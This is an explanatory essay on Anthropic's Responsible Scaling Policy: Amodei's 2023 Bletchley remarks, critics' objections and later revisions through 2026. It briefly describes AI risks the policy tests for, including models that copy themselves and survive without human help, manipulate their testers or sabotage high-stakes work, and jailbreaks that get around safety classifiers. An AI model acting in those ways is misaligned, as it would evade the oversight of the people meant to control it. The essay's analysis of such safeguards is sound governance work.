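# Dario Amodei's 2023 Bletchley remarks on Responsible Scaling Policies, and what came of them

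## What Amodei told governments at Bletchley

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, before any other major AI developer had published a similar policy. The RSP ties the development and release of the company's models to safeguards against catastrophic risk. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented it to governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and offered it as a prototype for regulation.

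The British government held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day. About 150 government leaders, executives, academics and civil society figures attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The United States and China both took part. A minister told the UK Parliament afterwards that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about AI's promise and dangers.

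Delegates could read the companies' safety policies before they arrived. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading developers to describe their practices in nine areas. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists these areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling", which meant that a developer would decide in advance which risks to watch for and how dangerous a model would have to be before work slowed or stopped. Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October, and on 27 October the government published seven companies' policies alongside its own guidance.

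### Where the idea came from

Amodei credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, and its testing team, ARC Evals, worked out the concept and advised Anthropic on its RSP. ARC Evals, which has since become a separate organisation called METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's policy came out. According to METR, a developer with an RSP states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

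Responsible Scaling Policies are built from if-then commitments. In each one, a developer promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards will be in place before the developer goes further. Karnofsky (2024), who had helped METR with the framing, later wrote this as a formula: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, with a delay if Y is not ready. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the commitment takes effect.

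### Why test often and decide early

Amodei's argument depended on a difference between two kinds of prediction. He told the summit that the general pace of AI progress is predictable because it is driven by computing power, and that the available computation was growing eightfold a year, with no slowdown likely in the next few years. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), presented to US senators that July, had broken the trend down: two to five times as many chips each year, chip speeds doubling every one to two years, and algorithms becoming about twice as efficient annually. Together, these multiply to roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year.

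Nobody can predict from that curve when a model will acquire a particular skill, whether it is passing medical exams or building biological weapons. Amodei asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous power its makers had not planned, such as a rocket boost. If AI develops this way, a developer cannot set dates for its safeguards in advance, because any date will be too early or too late. It has to test its models often and decide beforehand what it will do if it finds a dangerous capability.

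Amodei did not dwell on why the response must be decided first, but two reasons are easy to see. A company that names the required safeguards in advance knows what to start building, a benefit that METR stressed. And a company that waits to decide until it has a valuable and dangerous model will be deciding when it has the most to lose by stopping.

People can also support a conditional rule even if they largely disagree about how dangerous AI is. The rule halts development if the danger appears, which suits those who fear a catastrophe, and otherwise lets it continue, which suits those who think the fear is premature. METR added that this depends on the tests being accurate.

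Amodei had nonetheless given senators a rough forecast. He testified that Anthropic, in a six-month study with biosecurity experts, had found that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological attack, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them. The RSP was meant to work whether or not that forecast proved correct.

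### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered tier that pairs a degree of danger with required safeguards. It modelled the tiers loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Amodei described four ASLs.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses little or no catastrophic risk, like a chess program | Nothing further |
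| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous capability, but too weak or unreliable to matter much; Claude 2 and its rivals in 2023 | Follow current best practice, such as published model cards, outside testing and strong security |
| ASL-3 | Gives operationally useful help towards catastrophic misuse | Protect the model from non-state thieves; withstand expert attempts to extract dangerous help before release |
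| ASL-4 | Acts autonomously at a near-human level, or is the world's main source of a serious security threat (a provisional sketch) | Not yet settled; probably make an affirmative case for safety |

Amodei explained the ASL-3 threshold in terms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The written policy, Anthropic (2023), has a second trigger that he left out of the speech: early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A model meets this trigger if it succeeds on at least half of a set of tasks such as writing a simple computer worm. Under the policy, Anthropic judges the risk of misuse by comparing a model with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

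An affirmative case is a developer's argument that a model is safe, as opposed to a report that no danger was found. Amodei thought that making one at ASL-4 would probably require a detailed and precise understanding of the model's internal workings. Anthropic conceded in the RSP that this kind of affirmative evidence was generally out of reach in 2023.

### Six claims to check

The speech contained six claims that later events could bear out or contradict:

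1. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will neither deploy it nor train more powerful models until the matching safeguards are in place.
2. Anthropic tests for those capabilities at regular intervals as the computing power behind its models grows.
3. Anthropic will have defined ASL-4 rigorously by the time it reaches ASL-3.
4. At ASL-3, non-state thieves will be unable to steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and states will need significant effort to do so. The deployed version will never produce information that raises CBRN risk, even when world experts and AI engineers work together to extract it.
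5. The RSP is a formal directive of Anthropic's board, which ultimately answers to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A compliance officer is already in post, and a whistleblower policy will follow before ASL-3.
6. RSPs are a prototype for regulation and no substitute for it, and Anthropic wants companies and countries to build on one another's versions in a "race to the top".

### How a weapons finding would play out

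Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2, and the model is becoming able to coach someone through producing a pathogen. Under the 2023 policy, the company tests the model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power the model would have needed without any improvement in training methods, so better algorithms also increase it.

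Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin below the level of real concern. For example, a model might trigger the warning at 1 unit of effective compute and become dangerous at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests just short of 1 unit, finds nothing, and trains to almost 4 units before testing again. The second test then triggers the warning at just under two-thirds of the dangerous level. This works only if Anthropic has judged the margin correctly, and the company acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

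A model that refuses to discuss pathogens can still fail the test. The result depends on what the model could do after extra training costing less than 1% of the original training, because someone who stole the model could probably remove its refusals for that amount.

If the tests trigger a warning, Anthropic must pause training and investigate unless the ASL-3 security measures are already in place. If the tests prove too sensitive, the company writes better ones, amends the policy and resumes training. If the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security measures are ready. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights while executives consider whether to delete them.

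With good security, a company can keep a model and continue training, but it must meet separate conditions before releasing the model. Specialists in weapons and in prompting must first spend many dozens of hours per topic red-teaming the model (trying to make it misbehave) without getting seriously useful help from it. Anthropic must also run automated detectors for misuse, keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and promptly fix any newly discovered way around the safeguards. Amodei said meeting the release standard would take research breakthroughs.

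Amodei's wording here was stricter than the policy's. He told governments that the model must *never* produce the dangerous information, whereas the policy tests whether experts can extract it with enough accuracy, detail and frequency to "significantly" enable a catastrophe. He also did not mention the policy's escape clause. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments.

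### Who would hold the company to it

Amodei's first piece of practical advice to other companies was that senior people have to work on the RSP themselves. He reported spending 10–20% of his time on it for three months, writing several drafts from scratch and devising the ASL system, while one of his co-founders spent half their time on it over a similar period. He believed this showed employees that the leadership was serious.

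He also urged companies to write safety deadlines into their product plans, so that missing one would delay both training and products. He said Anthropic's security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had needed to hire heavily for a reasonable chance of having ASL-3 measures ready in time. In the RSP, Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Amodei pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a source of outside accountability. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority. Christiano was one of the first five. The policy's compliance officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reports to the board and the Trust every quarter and must point out any deficiencies. The Trust had less formal control over the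 RSP than the speech might suggest, because the board had to consult it about changes but did not need its consent. The Trust's appointees were also not yet a majority of the board in November 2023. Anthropic announced that they became one in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined.

### A prototype for law

Amodei closed by saying that governments could take the best parts of each company's policy and turn them into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight, while companies learned by carrying out their policies. He did not want governments to write Anthropic's RSP literally into law, because it was a first attempt and "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he added that fixed lists of requirements in the RSP had not worked as intended, and that such mistakes would be much harder for a legislature to correct than for a company.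 Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly, most recently as version 3.4 in July 2026.

Amodei's disclaimer that RSPs were not a substitute for regulation addressed an existing concern. AI safety researchers had already been arguing about RSPs online, and on 26 October METR had amended its own page after readers feared that it was offering voluntary policies in place of regulation.

"Race to the top" is Amodei's name for competition in which companies and countries copy and improve on one another's safety practices. For companies, this depends on the if-then structure. If every leading developer must have safeguards before it can train or sell a stronger model, the first to develop them can proceed first, which gives companies a commercial reason to fund safety research. Anthropic had made this case when it launched the RSP, with the proviso that other frontier developers would have to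 adopt the standard. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, expressed the same hope in City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety* the week before the summit. At Bletchley, Amodei extended the idea to countries.

At Bletchley, Amodei named no agency, deadline or penalty. He had been more specific in July, when he asked Congress to consider mandatory tests that every new model would have to pass before deployment. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee them, and accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

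Some of his listeners were ready to go further than company policies. Donelan chaired a roundtable on responsible scaling on the summit's first day. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports its conclusions that such policies were urgent, needed within "months, not years", and were "just the baseline", with governments still having to set standards and regulate. The UK Government also recorded that several participants suggested over the two days that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". Some also proposed that governments should in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe.

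## What critics objected to and how defenders replied

Before the summit, people argued over RSPs mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Amodei's speech partly answered one complaint. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that much of the criticism assumed RSPs would replace regulation, in which case they could be empty promises. He thought the case for them was much stronger if they served as prototypes for regulation. The speech did little to settle other complaints, which were about how the policies worked.

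### The burden of proof

When an Anthropic employee posted the remarks on LessWrong, one commenter wrote a long reply about the idea of an affirmative case. The commenter was glad Amodei had mentioned it, but said it could mean two things. In a strong version, the developer understands its system well enough to give formal or nearly formal guarantees about the dangers. In a weak version, the developer reports that red-teamers could not break the model with existing techniques, then releases it widely and scales up another tenfold. The commenter also cited a scorecard in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, rated Anthropic's RSP as not putting the burden of proof on developers, and agreed with that rating.

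That was a fair reading of the 2023 policy, which let Anthropic keep training unless its own tests showed danger. The policy's red-teaming standard for releasing an ASL-3 model looks a lot like the weak version, and Amodei expected to need an affirmative case that a model was safe only at ASL-4.

Another LessWrong commenter answered that a good RSP would put the burden of proving safety on the developer. Christiano, who had helped devise the idea, thought the affirmative case for safety in Anthropic's provisional plans for ASL-4 would require new science. So both sides wanted developers to prove safety eventually, and the dispute was largely about how soon. A critic who posted as Akash thought governments might be willing to start with a stricter rule than letting companies continue until someone showed a model was highly dangerous. He did not want regulators to build on the RSP at all.

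### Risk management without numbers

Simeon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued in October 2023 that RSPs fell short of the risk management that other hazardous industries practise. In those industries, a company or its regulator first states the highest tolerable probability of a given amount of harm. The company then lists the ways its product could cause that harm, estimates how likely each one is, and adds protections until the risk falls below the limit. Aviation regulators, for instance, set the limit for catastrophic failure of an aircraft system at about once in a billion flight hours.

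Anthropic's thresholds, the ASLs, describe what a model can do. They don't quantify how likely a disaster is once a model has those capabilities, or how much risk remains after safeguards are in place. Campos objected that the thresholds specified neither likelihood nor magnitude, and that the assessments covered too few risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the same lack of precision in Anthropic's wording. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world, and he asked whether that meant 99% confidence or 99.9%.

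Christiano put the probability that Anthropic's ASL-3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. That estimate is consistent with a 2% chance of missing the warning, which no aviation regulator would accept. Christiano conceded that the tests were very rough and wanted later ones to have a clearer relationship to risk, but he thought it better to publish concrete tests than to have none.

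Nobody has statistics on pandemics started with an AI's help, so any estimate of that risk would have rested on expert judgement, but it would still have given outsiders a figure to dispute. Campos thought the existing RSPs were harmful by default, because they let companies play down the danger and committed them to little.

### Stopping a release, or stopping training

Mowshowitz preferred to call the documents "responsible deployment policies". He thought Anthropic had set real conditions for releasing a dangerous model but almost none for creating one, since the company had to stop training only while its security was inadequate.

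Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that a company can improve its security at any time, whatever its models turn out to do. He concluded that the RSP did not specify any conditions under which Anthropic would stop training ever more powerful models. The omission matters if a model can be dangerous before release, for example by manipulating its testers. Mowshowitz expected that problem by ASL-4 and thought it might arise sooner.

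The best answer to Habryka was in the unfinished part of the policy. Christiano noted that Anthropic could not scale past ASL-3 until it had published, with the board's approval, a definition of ASL-4 and ways to test for it. The provisional safeguards included the affirmative case and security against determined states, and he expected that level of security to be extremely difficult to achieve. A company cannot just buy either safeguard when it needs it. Mowshowitz called these promises IOUs. Whether the RSP could cause a long halt in training therefore depended on rules that Anthropic had yet to write.

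He also worried about the provision that let Anthropic decide a test had been too sensitive, rewrite it and resume training. A company under commercial pressure could use that provision to dismiss a real alarm. But he saw that removing it would also cause a problem, because a company that can never cancel a false alarm has a reason to design tests that never trigger one, real or false.

Mowshowitz said he was judging the RSP as if he did not trust Anthropic, because governments or other companies might copy the rules, which would then have to work for people with worse intentions. This standard is reasonable for a policy offered as a prototype for regulation. He still gave Anthropic credit for its security commitments, for planning its finances around a possible pause, and for the months Amodei spent on the policy.

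### A race with safety rules is still a race

The LessWrong commenter criticized the speech most for what Amodei left out. The commenter argued that companies in a "race to the top" in safety measures could still race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The commenter wanted Amodei and other company leaders to admit that proving such a system safe might be extremely hard, and to welcome international coordination that could end the race.

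Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that RSPs start from the assumption that a company keeps scaling until it meets a reason to stop. He would have felt much better about companies that stayed where they were unless they really needed to go further, and that said in advance what would count as a need. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued in an October 2023 paper that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for a multinational body to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used to train a model.

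Campos saw the same problem in the RSP's escape clause for emergencies caused by a reckless rival, which he called a "white knight" clause. Every developer can think of itself as the careful one, so if they all adopt such a clause, each can cite the others as its reason to go faster. Mowshowitz thought a company in that position should have to break its policy openly and accept the consequences.

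Karnofsky, a leading defender of RSPs, wrote in 2023 that the world was not ready for advanced AI and that a worldwide pause would be the best outcome, but he did not think that was an available option. He thought a partial pause might stop only the more careful developers, or end in a burst of rapid progress. He regarded RSPs as a good compromise among people with very different views of the danger. His main worry was that governments would treat them as sufficient and either do nothing or only write the existing policies into law.

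Christiano agreed that even very good RSPs would not eliminate the risk. He thought a durable, global and enforced pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce it further, but would be hard to achieve and have major downsides, and he did not want it to be the only option. He thought RSPs could provide most of the benefit. He also thought the risk in 2023 was still low enough that a company could defensibly continue developing AI if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to growing danger.

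Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, appealed most directly to people who wanted a pause. He argued in October 2023 that anyone who supports a pause presumably has some idea of what would allow it to end, and should try to get that condition written into RSPs. A company whose model became dangerous would then have to meet the condition or stay paused, and would have a strong reason to move money and staff from scaling to safety research.

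This is a good argument for a policy that contains such conditions. Habryka complained that defenders kept switching between an ideal RSP and the only real one, Anthropic's. The LessWrong user aysja rejected the language of compromise, writing that if someone wants to kill you, you do not negotiate over how many limbs to give up. She argued that a compromise is worth having only if the tests detect the behaviour that matters, and she doubted that they would.

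### The racing objection in 2026

By 2026 critics were objecting specifically to the race for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic was both warning about this and pursuing it. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, staff and the public. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

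According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the share sale. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of, among other things, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause from the RSP that February.

Soares and Miotti both signed, as did Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They could all sign because the text urges people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but does not call for a halt to AI development. The long list of signatories is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence that they share the 2023 objection about racing.

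Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre stated that objection much more plainly in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he called on Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI at once and to press for binding laws that would make its competitors do the same. The institute also pointed to Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the RSP's definition of dramatically faster AI progress.

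Soares was less certain that building the technology was wrong in itself. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he said he was unsure whether a company may build something that threatens everyone because it expects to be safer than its rivals. But he was confident that a company which takes on that responsibility must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force the choice, and he did not think Anthropic was doing so.

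### Amodei's reply

Amodei had already given part of his answer in October, in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked and drawn heavy criticism, and Calvin thought the company's response avoided the main issue. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced Calvin's list of nine reasons for concern, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, Claude's lead role in 26% of AI development tasks, the weaker RSP, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

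Amodei replied on 21 October that many of these things followed from the company's basic strategy. He argued that a race to the top works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei regarded the spending on chips and computing as ordinary business and defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three matters better, including the draft bill and the comment about second place.

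He also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few organisations that defend against such attacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a good part of a several-month lead.

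This is evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety. It also supports the distinction Mowshowitz drew in 2023, because Anthropic had already trained the models and was holding back their release. The other eight decisions included strict biological safeguards, support for a California safety law and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. None of the nine was a pause in training. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had been expensive, though he believed that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

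The following month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tried to clarify what he meant by a race to the top. He meant showing that responsible practices were possible and letting market pressure spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else built unsafe AI. He gave hiring as an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

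Amodei admitted that there was a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that last point. He now wanted the industry to slow down and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. That is closer to what the LessWrong commenter had asked for in 2023, though the commenter had wanted to end the race altogether.

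Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing other companies into both. He considers this a poor trade because he believes the safety practices at the "top" are still far from adequate. He also pointed to a concession in Amodei's essay that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep part of its influence.

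The value of Anthropic's lead is also uncertain. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thought Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success was extremely useful for influencing policy. But CA23 expected the company to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety research when it mattered most.

### Would the company hold, and would governments act?

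Much of this argument depends on two predictions, the first of which is whether a company will keep to its policy when doing so is expensive. Christiano thought that requiring the board to approve and publish any change would at least make the decision deliberate, but he also wanted effective independent oversight. Mowshowitz wanted outside control only over changes that loosened the policy, and was happy for Anthropic to tighten it alone.

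Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether voluntary policies make good regulation more likely. Christiano believed they did, because outsiders could see what each company had promised and press for more. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. Akash feared they did, because governments have limited attention and political will and might use up both on something too weak.

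## Whether Anthropic kept the commitments he described

Five of Amodei's six claims were about Anthropic's own conduct. The company built the ASL-3 safeguards he had described and kept testing its models, with some lapses. But in March 2025 it dropped the promise to define ASL-4 in advance, and in February 2026 it dropped the general promise to stop training when its safeguards fell short. Anthropic published both changes, and its board had always been able to amend the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, lists the revisions in its changelog.

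| Version | In force from | Main changes to what Amodei described |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The policy he presented |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer testing interval; looser rules on how to test and which safeguards to use |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans and industry recommendations replace the general promise to pause |
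| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer automated-research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports |

### Testing on schedule

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, though one reading of the policy required an amendment. Some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to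 establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed no more than minimal risk to safety. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious, because a model looks safer than it is if testers don't bring out its full capabilities. Without an established margin, nobody could be confident that the tests would give warning before a model became dangerous.

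Version 2.0 dealt with these problems partly by relaxing the rules. Anthropic now had to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements after a model's main training. It said the three-month schedule had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin, because it did not think the science of evaluation could yet support such a precise figure. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which had been a trigger for ASL-3, now led only to further testing.

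The new version was stricter in one respect: Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, rather than only run a set of agreed tests. This partly met the demands of critics who wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, but the case concerned what the model could do, not whether the safeguards would work.

Under version 3.0 and its successors, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

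One premise of the original schedule, that computing power drove AI progress, has become less accurate since Amodei presented it to governments. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. The 2023 rule could account for this because effective compute includes algorithmic improvements, but a regulator who counted only chips would have missed much of the growth.

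### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The release standard was mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. A model on general release had to withstand intensive red-teaming, but Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and trusted users.

The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic planned to back these up with slower monitoring of conversations and a rapid response to any new jailbreak, a trick for getting around the safeguards.

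In its February 2026 self-assessment, Anthropic credited the RSP with pushing it to build better classifiers and reported that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. It took that step without being certain that its models had passed the threshold. This is good evidence for Amodei's basic idea, because the company named a danger and a response in 2023 and acted when the danger looked close.

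Amodei's promise that a released model would *never* produce the dangerous information was too strong. Anthropic now expects to keep the risk of misuse low but gives no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It raised its estimate of the earlier risk, though no higher than "low".

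Anthropic also narrowed its security commitment. Amodei had said that non-state thieves would be unable to steal an ASL-3 model's weights. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards, excluded sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" state-compromised insiders. A skilled employee who steals weights alone is a non-state thief, so the new commitment was narrower than the one Amodei had described to governments.

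Anthropic argued that ASL-3 addresses dangers that arise when many people can use an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. Anthropic may be right about the odds, but a single thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model.

### The ASL-4 definition that never came

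On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. It said that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same policy revision did add some detail about later dangers, including a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

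Anthropic withdrew one of the promises that Mowshowitz had called IOUs shortly before it was due. In February 2026 the company still described its higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "largely undefined". This weakens Christiano's reply to Habryka, which relied on the withdrawn promise.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's changelog summarises the original promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The 2025 text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept this principle for deployment. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and it had checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

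Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer whose model passes a threshold should make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic said it could not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's own plans are more modest and vary by danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections. For models that might sabotage high-stakes work, it commits to describing their capabilities and its monitoring, which is more a duty to report than to protect. For automated research, it commits to pursuing goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Anthropic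 grades its own progress on the Roadmap and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it is missing them.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that passes the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. It has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case Campos worried about in 2023.

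Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

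Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it thought Washington had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

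In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the RSP, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was making commitments it could not later change.

They had good reason to think so. Amodei mentioned no exception to the governments, and the escape clause in the 2023 policy covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic now describes the old policy as a promise to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It also says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company therefore changed the policy without the kind of emergency the escape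 clause described, using its ordinary power to amend it before the harder commitments could bind the company.

In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. He regards flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and expects it to have some influence on what Anthropic does. I've no reason to

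 doubt that, but a policy this flexible gives outsiders much less to hold the company to.

### Who checks the Risk Reports

The RSP remains a directive of the board. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate.

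The Trust has used these powers sparingly. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request an outside review of the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should request one next time. Anthropic did set up the internal channel Amodei had promised, which lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy.

Outside review has already proved useful. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in the February Risk Report that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

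### The automated-research threshold

That possibility became the policy's next test. A model passes the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

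Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the combined gain would be 81-fold a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of their usual progress.

Ajeya Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers would need to speed up even more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. She assumed that better algorithms depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, so doubling or tripling algorithmic progress without more computing power would take four to nine times as much research work. She raised her estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easiest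 ideas first. Her figure is very uncertain, but it explains why Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough.

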